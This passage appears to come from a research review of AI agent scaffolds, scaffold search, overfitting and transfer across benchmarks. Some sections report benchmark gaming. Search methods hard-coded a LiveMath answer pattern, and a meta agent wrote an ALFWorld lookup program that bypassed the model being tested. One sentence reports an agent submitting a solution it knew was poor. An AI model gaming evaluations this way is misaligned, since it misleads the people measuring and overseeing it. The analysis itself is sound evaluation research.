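Meta-Harness opens with the claim that changing the scaffold around a fixed model can produce a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite this figure from earlier work and did not measure it themselves.

The probable source is *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), which tested coding agents on developing a commercial mobile app. The best combinations of agent and model completed only 12% of the tasks. The paper illustrates how much results varied for the same model by comparing the coding tool Cursor, at 12%, with a weaker agent. A sixfold gap would put that agent at 2%.

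If the claim originated there, it describes a difference of ten percentage points between two agents that both failed nearly every task. The two are also an extreme pair of finished products that differ in their prompts, tools and handling of context. Ten points is a real difference, and the paper reasonably takes it as a sign that work on tools and context improves performance. But it is smaller than the gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which sound less impressive because Zheng and colleagues report them in percentage points.

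### Evidence for small scaffold effects

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, rates models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete about half the time. METR usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is little more than a basic loop in which the model calls a tool and gets the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

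Some readers suspected that these scaffolds understated the models' abilities, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see how far chance could explain any difference, it used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with repetition, and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

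METR also checked its own test for faults. It rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It gave Opus in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Judging by the logs, some weaknesses came from using these products without a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

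This is good evidence against the idea that commercial scaffolds make models vastly better at working alone, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. METR thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might do much better in Codex, although it doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR had therefore matched each model with the more suitable of its two scaffolds, which makes the baseline strong.

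In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with two models on 50 terminal tasks, allowing 15 minutes per attempt. For a given model, the success rates of any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and the confidence intervals included zero for all but the largest gap. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

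The number of tokens used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own pattern of failures, which was the same with both models. Failures in Goose were mostly reasoning errors, while OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking its work or to run out of turns, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. A scaffold that has little effect on the success rate can thus still greatly affect how much an agent costs and how long it takes. Li and colleagues found a similar cost gap with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, it cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also scored eight points lower.

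### Why the results disagree

How much the scaffold appears to matter depends largely on the baseline. METR compared well-made commercial agents with general scaffolds that it had used and corrected for years, and found no clear difference. Zheng and colleagues included a scaffold in which most patches failed to apply, and found a difference of 54 points. An experiment that starts from a broken or minimal scaffold measures the performance lost to defects along with the value of good design. This also applies to Self-Harness's gains over its bare starting scaffold.

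The answer also depends on which models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does, a claim they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They tested it with three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

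Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked those models because a leaderboard showed them close together, and built scaffolds ranging from minimal, with no retries or checks, to elaborate. The experiment therefore had little variation between models and plenty between scaffolds. They limit their thesis to comparable models and don't present 7.8 as a universal ratio. But that limit makes the thesis partly true by construction, because when models are chosen for similar performance, most of the variation has to come from something else.

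The formula from *MedicalHarness* shows how much such choices matter. Wang and colleagues published the shares for their own medical tasks. The shares in the other rows below were calculated by applying the formula to scores published by Li and colleagues and by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

| Tasks | What varied | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 closely matched models, 3 scaffolds from minimal to elaborate | 3% | 88% | 9% |
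| ALE-CLI, professional work | 5 models, 4 existing scaffolds | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| TUA-Bench, general terminal use | the same 5 models and 4 scaffolds | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Medical tasks | 5 open-weight models, 5 existing scaffolds | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, hard terminal tasks | the same models and scaffolds as ALE-CLI | 88% | 2% | 10% |

Variation between repeated runs accounts for 18% in the medical row. The other rows don't separate out this variation and include most of it in the interaction share, so their interaction shares are somewhat too high.

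The scaffold's share ranges from 2% to 88%. Even with the same five models and four scaffolds, it was 36% on TUA-Bench and 2% on Terminal-Bench 4. Every combination scored between 50% and 67% on TUA-Bench, so differences between scaffolds could account for more of the spread. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4 ranged from 3% to 60%, because one model failed at least nine tasks in ten in every scaffold while another solved about half or more. The choice of scaffold still changed Claude Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench 4 by 27 points, but the scaffold's share was only 2% because no scaffold was much better for the models in general, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

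Leaderboards similarly make the scaffold look more important, because people usually compare only the top entries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that the six leading models on one SWE-bench Pro leaderboard were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a move to Claude Code. A buyer choosing among those six models should think hard about the scaffold, but the comparison excludes every weaker model and so misses most of the effect that the choice of model has on performance.

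Some tasks depend more on the scaffold than others, and long tasks give it more chances to lose information or stop too soon. Wang and colleagues switched off automatic summaries of older history in a scaffold with a limited input size. On long browser tasks, such as resolving insurance denials across several hospital websites, this cut the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 44% to 5%, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the summaries made no clear difference on short clinical calculations. Other differences between tasks matter too. In *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, three scaffolds differed by up to 21 points on a small version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* and by at most 7 on SWE-bench Lite, although both consist of bug reports.

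Often a scaffold helps mainly by getting the agent to submit an answer at all. In the medical study, the share of runs that produced an answer to calculation and record-search tasks differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points. On the questions that a model answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents finish normally and leave output the grader can read, for four scaffolds and four models. A pairing of model and scaffold that did better on one benchmark than their separate averages predicted could do worse than predicted on another. Delivering answers more reliably makes an agent more useful, but it is different from making the model better at medicine or programming.

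Weaker models usually benefit more from a good scaffold. The 27-point and 12-point ranges in *Claw-SWE-Bench* fit that pattern, and Li and colleagues report that *Harness-Bench* (2026), which now compares seven scaffolds on 300 tasks, also found weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold. In figures that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, the gap between a minimal scaffold and the model maker's own was about 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 2 for the later and stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The two models come from different companies, so this comparison is only suggestive. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models in any of these studies, lost nearly half its score in a scaffold that didn't suit it.

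Some of the fit between a model and a scaffold comes from training. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a method that trains a model while it works inside an existing scaffold. Training one Qwen model this way raised its score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its maker's own scaffold, but by 22.6 points in Codex, probably because earlier training had already adapted the model to Qwen Code. Testing such a model in an unfamiliar scaffold will therefore show a large scaffold effect, partly because the model hasn't been trained in that scaffold.

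If this adaptation were decisive, each model would do best in its maker's scaffold. *Harness-Bench* cites an earlier study, AgencyBench, that found this for proprietary models. The newer results from Li and colleagues are mixed. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it finished 7.9 points behind OpenHands. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. The makers' scaffolds can evidently be improved on, but the better choice depends on the model and the task. A scaffold tuned by search for one model may therefore not suit the next.

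Scaffold search makes the division even harder to draw, because a model writes the scaffold. Hao and colleagues used the small GPT-5-mini as the backbone model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the meta agent, which writes the scaffolds. Across 13 sets of tasks, these scaffolds averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best hand-made design. The gain was under two points on bug reports from two large Python projects and 12.5 points on problems with the numerical library NumPy. When GPT-5-mini was also the meta agent, the search failed to beat the hand-made designs in most domains. If researchers tested each model with each scaffold, all of the improvement would count as a scaffold effect, even though a better model was needed to produce it.

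## Whether the gains hold up against equal spending and new tasks

A scaffold search runs an agent hundreds or thousands of times before anyone reports a score, so there are two possible objections to a reported gain. The agent might have done just as well with the old scaffold if it had received as many attempts. The search may also have fitted the scaffold to the tasks later used to score it, in which case the gain would disappear on other tasks. Both objections apply to the Terminal-Bench gains of Self-Harness and Meta-Harness. During 2026, several groups ran experiments that test these objections.

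### More attempts with the old scaffold

Test-time scaling means using more computation on each task without changing the model or the scaffold. In parallel sampling, the agent attempts the same task several times independently and submits one of the results. In sequential refinement, it makes one attempt, reads a summary of that attempt, and tries again, repeating until the budget runs out. With five attempts at the login bug, parallel sampling would produce five separate patches, while sequential refinement would produce one patch and four revisions of it.

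The agent must also choose which attempt to submit. If it can run the grader's tests, it submits any attempt that passes. If it can't, the model chooses the one it judges best among parallel attempts, or submits the last of its sequential ones.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods as baselines for scaffold search on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting each time from a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. The search method was AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), in which a meta agent edits prompts, tools, memory and the code that runs between model calls. Every method had five attempts per task, which in scaffold search meant five rounds with one attempt per task in each. The paper also tested a variant that rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.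 These are the average percentages of tasks solved across the three models.

| | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Separate scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

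Without tests, scaffold evolution did no better than a single attempt with the starting scaffold, while parallel sampling gained four points and raised the scores of all three models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% under evolution, probably because the meta agent had only its own assessment of what had gone wrong. Small differences in these results mean little because the single-attempt score varied between measurements. Wang and colleagues measured it separately for the two settings, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% one time and 56.9% the other.

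When parallel sampling can use the grader's tests, it beats scaffold evolution by 12 points at pass@1, but the comparison is unfair. Parallel sampling makes five attempts and uses those tests to select one, so its "pass@1" is really the old scaffold's pass@5. Deploying such an agent requires a reliable test for every new task. Some users have one, such as a proof checker or circuit simulator. The owner of the login page has only the repository's tests, which failed to catch the bug.

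A fairer comparison gives each method five attempts. On that basis, scaffold evolution solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% for parallel sampling. The whole deficit comes from GPT-5.4 mini, for which evolution solved 64.6% and parallel sampling 74.1%. The methods performed about equally well for the two larger models.

This accounting leaves out the advantage of reusing a good scaffold. A developer runs the search once and can use the scaffold on every later task, while parallel sampling takes five attempts per task, four more than a single run with the scaffold. Five rounds of search on 89 tasks take 445 attempts, so parallel sampling would use that many extra attempts after about 110 new tasks. But reuse is only worthwhile if the scaffold helps with new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among scaffolds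 and 34 for the final test. On the final tasks, the evolved scaffolds averaged 63.2%, the same as the starting scaffold. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it gives no reason to expect one.

Judging from the logs, the reason may be that many of the meta agent's edits, though sensible, recorded the fix for one task instead of a better way of working. In the variant that rewrites the scaffold for each task, one edit put facts about a particular dataset into the prompt, and another named the exact version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent can often rediscover such facts within a single attempt, so recording them saves time but rarely lets the agent solve a task it otherwise couldn't.

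A user could also combine a better scaffold with repeated attempts, but the two benefits overlap. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports three scaffold searches on each of three benchmarks, with up to 64 or 128 attempts per task for the optimized agents. On all three benchmarks, the average gain over the old scaffold was smaller with the maximum number of attempts than with a single attempt. Much of the single-attempt gain therefore came from greater reliability on tasks that the old scaffold could already solve occasionally. In text classification, all three optimized agents scored below a larger model when each had 64 attempts.

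In mathematical discovery too, elaborate designs have shown no reliable advantage at equal spending. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied programs that repeatedly ask a model to improve a candidate solution, such as an arrangement of circles in a square. The harness decides which earlier candidate the model revises next, and the baseline always chose the best so far. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs split equally among the harnesses within each combination. No harness was reliably best, and elaborate ones based on the evolutionary system OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. It worked better to start several harnesses, drop those with weak early scores and give their budget to the rest.

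### What the search had learned

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimated how much of a search's gain each objection explains. Let S(H) be the score of the starting scaffold and S(H′) the score of the scaffold that the search selected, both on the search's own tasks. They divide the gain, S(H′) − S(H), into three parts:

T = S(H with as much computation as H′) − S(H)

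O = S(H′) − S(H′ with shortcuts disabled)

G = S(H′ with shortcuts disabled) − S(H with as much computation as H′)

T is the gain that extra computation alone would have produced. O is overfitting, the gain that depends on quirks of the benchmark, and G is the rest of the gain. An AI agent looks for shortcuts that exploit these quirks, and a person checks the ones it proposes. They will probably miss some, so the estimate of O is a minimum and the estimate of G is a maximum.

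Ding and colleagues tested three search methods this way, including Meta-Harness and AHE, and found statistically significant gains in 21 of 25 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. These shares depend on the tasks, as averaging the published figures within each benchmark shows.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
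|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text world | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, creative association | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug reports | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath, which account for more than half of the settings, have quirks that are easy to exploit. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search included an option stating that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern and wrote it into their scaffolds. The held-out questions contained the same pattern, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. With the smallest model, one scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included that option, but only 22 of the other 71.

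In ALFWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 served as the meta agent for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It wrote a 503-line program that listed where 47 kinds of object were likely to be. The program solved every task used in the search without calling the small model, and it also worked on held-out tasks. Opus had in effect solved the benchmark in advance, and the small model had learned nothing about household tasks.

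Real bug reports seem to offer fewer shortcuts, so the results on SWE-bench Verified are more favorable to scaffold search. Even there, the remainder doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit, since two of the five scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out bugs although the method had assigned their whole gain to the remainder. Choosing scaffolds by their scores on separate validation tasks is only a partial remedy, as it raised the held-out score in ten of 16 settings and lowered it in the other six.

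### Unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues thought that Terminal-Bench might leave too little room for scaffold search to help. Models already solve most of its tasks with a command line and a basic prompt, and the remaining failures may come from weak reasoning or missing knowledge. They therefore tried long, unfamiliar games that left plenty of room for improvement and gave detailed feedback during play.

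One set was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games played on a colored grid. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by acting. The score for each completed level is a human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

On the 25 public games, Wang and colleagues compared an agent limited to sequential refinement in a fixed scaffold with one that could rewrite its scaffold as it played. Both started from a version of VISTA, a strong hand-built scaffold, with its memory functions switched off. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% for each model. On five games and simulators from EdgeBench, where agents had 12 hours per task,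 the relative gain averaged 11%.

Most of the agents' scaffold changes on ARC-AGI-3 involved writing and using small tools. Claude wrote about 11 per game and used them about 132 times. In one game, GPT misread the symbols on the screen. When it could edit only its memory, it finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. More attempts would have helped much less if GPT had kept misreading the symbols.

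These are large gains over a strong baseline, but the budget limited only game actions (2,000 per game). Writing and running tools didn't count, so the two methods may have used very different numbers of tokens. Each agent also built its scaffold for the game it was playing, so the result shows that scaffold changes can help an agent adapt to an unfamiliar task, but not that the improved scaffold would help with the next task.

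### Scaffolds that models build for themselves

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether such scaffolds carry over to other games. They gave a model a coding tool and a nearly empty repository, and asked it to write a complete scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3. In each of two rounds, the same model played five development games in that scaffold, read the logs and scores, and revised the scaffold's code with no human edits. They ran every version on 20 other games, which the model never saw while building or revising.

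They ran the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 lineages, each a scaffold and its two revisions. By the second revision, scores had risen by an average of 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit could be zero or quite useful. Fifteen lineages improved and 12 got worse. The average gain was 5.62 points larger on the development games, and the interval for that difference is entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the development scores overstated the improvement.

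Some individual changes were much larger. One GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold's score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 after a revision to its memory and its limits on actions. Another scaffold's score fell from 43.95 to 21.99 over two revisions, which replaced a continuing chain of reasoning with separate calls and short notes. That scaffold's cost per game also fell, from $31.39 to $7.18. Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated each version only once, but when they repeated the evaluation for three lineages, they again found one large gain and one large loss.

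The models could have kept their existing scaffold, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. A simple rule of picking whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games would have produced an average held-out gain of 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule would have kept the original scaffold in nine lineages and cut the number that got worse from 12 to five. Lehmann and Vahdati devised it after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test. Still, it is an ordinary precaution that most scaffold searches already include in some form.

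Scaffolds developed under human guidance have done far better on the same games, reaching 100 on every public game with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Claude Opus 5. One of these was Tycho, which Lehmann and Vahdati helped build. In a simple scaffold, Sol scored 38.3 on the public set. The scaffolds that Opus 5 built for itself at its higher effort setting averaged 39.95 on the 20 held-out games after two revisions. They called the model 14 to 18 times per game, compared with roughly 600 to 1,060 calls in Tycho.

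The comparison somewhat favors Tycho. Its developers used all the public games to choose among versions, so its perfect score, too, comes from familiar tasks. People also had more freedom than the models, which had only two rounds of revision. But the gap is so wide that much better scaffolds for these models clearly exist, and the models did not find them.

The gap also narrowed with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The scaffolds it built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the held-out games, and the official leaderboard lists the model at 99.9 with a simple scaffold that preserves its earlier reasoning. This supports Brown's prediction that better models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, at least for this benchmark.

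### From one benchmark to another

Several groups have taken a scaffold that a search developed on one benchmark and run it unchanged on others. The best results come from *RRSI*, whose search method includes rules against overfitting. The search allows fewer edits per candidate in later rounds, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A critic rejects any edit that contains names or answers from the benchmark. The search also accepts higher token use only if the score rises enough to justify it, and looks for parts of the scaffold that no longer help and could be deleted.

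With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this search raised scores by 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks it had used, and by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. A separate search on legal tasks raised the score on those tasks by only 1.1 points, from an already high 89.4. It raised scores on three other benchmarks of professional work by 3.5 to 4.7 points, with the largest gain on JobBench. Four earlier methods, including Meta-Harness and AHE, produced larger gains on the legal tasks but changed the average on the other three benchmarks by between −1.7 and +0.9 points.

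This is the strongest evidence here that a search can find generally useful improvements, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the gains come from extra computation. The scaffold from the legal search used about 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting scaffold. *RRSI* compares it with the starting scaffold and other searches, but not with the starting scaffold given the same extra computation. The paper accepts that extra computation explains part of the gain.

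Other papers report smaller gains on new tasks. In *ModularRSI* (2026), a search on terminal tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 75.8%, and a search on bug reports raised Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 49.4%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a four-round search on three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The resulting scaffold helped with other tasks of that kind and with another model, but not clearly with unrelated research tasks. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that its evolved scaffold beat Claude Code with the same model by one task out of 41 held-out tasks (68.3% to 65.9%).

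The same search method can also succeed or fail depending on how many tasks it runs between revisions. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, ran AHE on a mixture of terminal tasks and difficult academic questions. When the meta agent revised the scaffold after every 20 tasks, the score on held-out tasks of the same kinds rose by 9.1 points, and the score on questions from other subjects rose by 6.3. The held-out score fell by 14.5 points when it revised after every 10 tasks, and by 16.4 when it revised after every 80. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 10 tasks gave the meta agent too little evidence per revision, and 80 gave it more than it could analyze properly. The 9.1-point gain amounts to five of 55 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the losses are too large to dismiss.

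Scaffolds also did not transfer reliably between models. A scaffold that evolved with DeepSeek's model raised the held-out score of a GLM model by 7.3 points but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 3.6. One that evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points but lowered the GLM model's by 7.3. Judging by the logs, the models seem to have made different mistakes, so a fix for one could hinder another.

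Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared models as meta agents, giving each one a simple scaffold, a fixed budget for testing changes and a final test on hidden tasks. The study covers 111 scored runs on four sets of tasks. It reports the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A score that rises from 40% to 70% gives g = 0.5. Claude Opus 5 was the best meta agent on three of the four sets. Its best average results were 0.63 on questions about office documents, 0.48 on research questions and 0.29 on terminal tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on research and terminal tasks were too small to distinguish from zero. Most runs scored lower on the hidden test than their best validation score.

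These gains were measured on unseen tasks under a closely controlled budget, so they are better evidence than most earlier reports. But the unseen tasks came from the same benchmark as the tasks used in the search, and Ursekar and colleagues deliberately chose starting scaffolds with obvious room for improvement. The office-document scaffold had about 130 lines of code, three tools and a generic prompt. As with Self-Harness, an unknown part of the gain therefore comes from adding what an ordinary well-built scaffold would already have.

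### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Compounding matters far more than the size of any single gain, because small gains that compound could eventually produce a very capable agent without any new training. Experiments so far show little sign that gains compound.

In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, the first revision raised the held-out score in 15 of 27 lineages, and the second did so in only 12. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 from five to ten, the evolved scaffold's held-out gain fell from 1.2 points to −0.3. In *EMHO* (2026), a study of scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects, scores on the tasks used for the search held steady or rose in later rounds of several searches, while held-out performance leveled off or declined.

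Later rounds can also undo earlier progress. In one of Zheng and colleagues' runs, the starting agent solved 34 of 80 training tasks. After the fourth pass through the tasks, it solved only six because an edit had broken the code that assembled its messages. The next pass repaired the fault, and the final agent solved 43. Another run, which used only academic questions, gained 7.3 points on held-out tasks by its third pass but ended with a score of zero. Keeping old versions would limit the damage, but it wouldn't make later improvements easier to find.

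*ModularRSI* is a partial exception, since its scores rose fairly steadily over successive rounds, though by a total of only 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.0 on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that improvements can accumulate, but it doesn't show that they speed up.

In most of these experiments, the search also improved only the agent that did the tasks. The model and coding tool that wrote the revisions stayed the same, which made the gains less likely to compound. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes systems such as Hyperagents that can also edit their own meta agent, the part that writes the revisions. In these systems, the agent that performs best now may not produce the best successors. The Huxley–Gödel Machine tries to address this by judging an agent partly by the quality of its descendants.

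Better models clearly improve the search. With the task, budget and coding tool fixed, Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive GPT releases as meta agents on the office-document questions, and the share of possible improvement they achieved rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Five Claude Opus releases improved less steadily, with results between 0.37 and 0.59. Scaffold search is therefore getting stronger, but so far the clearest reason is that companies keep training better models to run it.

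## Whether scaffolding is cheap, and whether its benefit lasts

The usual argument for taking scaffolds seriously is that they improve results, cost little compared with training, need no access to a model's weights, and can be built by many people. The argument depends on the low cost, because even a modest or unreliable gain matters if it costs almost nothing.

### The four premises

Scaffolds clearly improve results over a bare model or a crude scaffold, but their gains over a good alternative are often too small to detect. The premise that scaffolding doesn't require access to the model's weights is more certain, because a scaffold only has to call the model, which any paying customer can do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also points out that a harness is cheaper and quicker to revise than a model.

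Many people build scaffolds. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted more than 1,600 contributors to five open-source coding agents, all launched within a seven-month period in 2025. Someone without the skill can also ask a strong model to write a scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on questions about what other people believe. Between them, the best scaffolds corrected 97% of the errors the small model made alone. Some corrections came from enforcing the answer format, which would help on any task, but others came from turning regularities in the benchmark into fixed rules, which probably wouldn't help elsewhere.

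Whether scaffolds are cheap to develop depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million. A search by Hu and colleagues cost at most about $500, a hundred-thousandth as much, but it used short questions. In MLE-bench, an agent may work for a whole day on each of 75 machine-learning competitions. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, estimate that 24 hours on the processor they used costs between $24 and $85. Running one scaffold once on all 75 tasks would therefore cost roughly $1,800 to $6,400 in hardware alone. A search that tried 60 scaffolds, as Meta-Harness did, would cost more than $100,000. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, but few hobbyists could afford it.

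For most users, training cost is also the wrong comparison. Their alternative to a scaffold is a better model, whose developer has spread the cost of training over many customers.

### Gains measured in training compute

To compare enhancements that different papers had tested on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement's benefit. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model of the same family would need training compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

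For example, suppose that ten times the training compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, and that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A scaffold that adds 7 points is then worth 10^(7/10), or about five times the compute. More generally, if k times the compute adds G points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of:

CEG = k^(g/G)

Davidson and colleagues applied this to a technique for checking math solutions, in which a verifier learns to judge every step, not just the final answer. The technique added 8 points. Based on a larger model's results, 200 times the compute would have added 20 points, so the technique was equivalent to increasing compute about 8 times (200^(8/20)).

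Their survey covers techniques published up to 2023, for models now long out of date. Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Any additional training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Few of these figures concern scaffolding, which has only three entries. Tree of Thoughts searches through partial lines of reasoning, and Parsel splits a programming problem into small functions and tests combinations of them. Davidson and colleagues didn't have enough data to estimate a gain for either. The third entry is agents, and the summary gives a figure for only one, LATS, which explores many possible actions and learns from failed ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. GPT-4 had used an estimated ten times as much training compute, so the gain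 from LATS was equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training compute.

LATS needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much compute per answer, so much of its gain may come from that extra compute. Repeated attempts alone can produce a large compute-equivalent gain. By generating 1,000 times as many candidate solutions, a small version of the coding system AlphaCode beat a version trained with about 100 times as much compute.

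The conversion is also sensitive to its inputs, because the points appear in an exponent. If ten times the compute added 5 points instead of 10, the same 7-point scaffold would have a gain of 25. If it added 20 points, the gain would be only 2.2. A very large gain can therefore mean either that an enhancement is very good or that training does little for that benchmark. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own estimates implausibly high.

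Compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for many agent tasks. A bare model can't open the second file in the login bug however much compute goes into its training, so the gain from a tool that opens files would be infinite. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different agent designs on the same tasks instead, and most later studies have done so. They also warned that researchers tend to choose benchmarks that favor their own technique, and that extra training usually helps with a wider range of tasks than an enhancement does. A scaffold with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore rarely as useful as training the model with five times the compute.

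### How many uses repay a search

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked whether a search like Hu and colleagues' recovers its cost. They used the same four kinds of question and ran three versions of the search. In the original version, the meta agent receives every earlier design and its score. In the second, it receives only the seven hand-made designs that start the archive, so it can't learn from its own earlier designs. In the third, it receives the seven best designs so far. These are the average scores on held-out questions from three runs of each version.

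| Test | Best hand-made design | Search sees all designs | Search sees only hand-made designs | Search sees best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Grade-school math in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Mixed school and college subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

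The original search did worse on average than the version that ignored earlier designs. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gap in math is more than ten points. When the meta agent was shown only the best earlier designs, the search did about as well as the version that ignored them, but no better. The search apparently worked by writing many scaffolds and keeping a lucky or clever one, and hardly built on earlier results, possibly because the meta agent saw only scores and not the full logs that later helped Meta-Harness.

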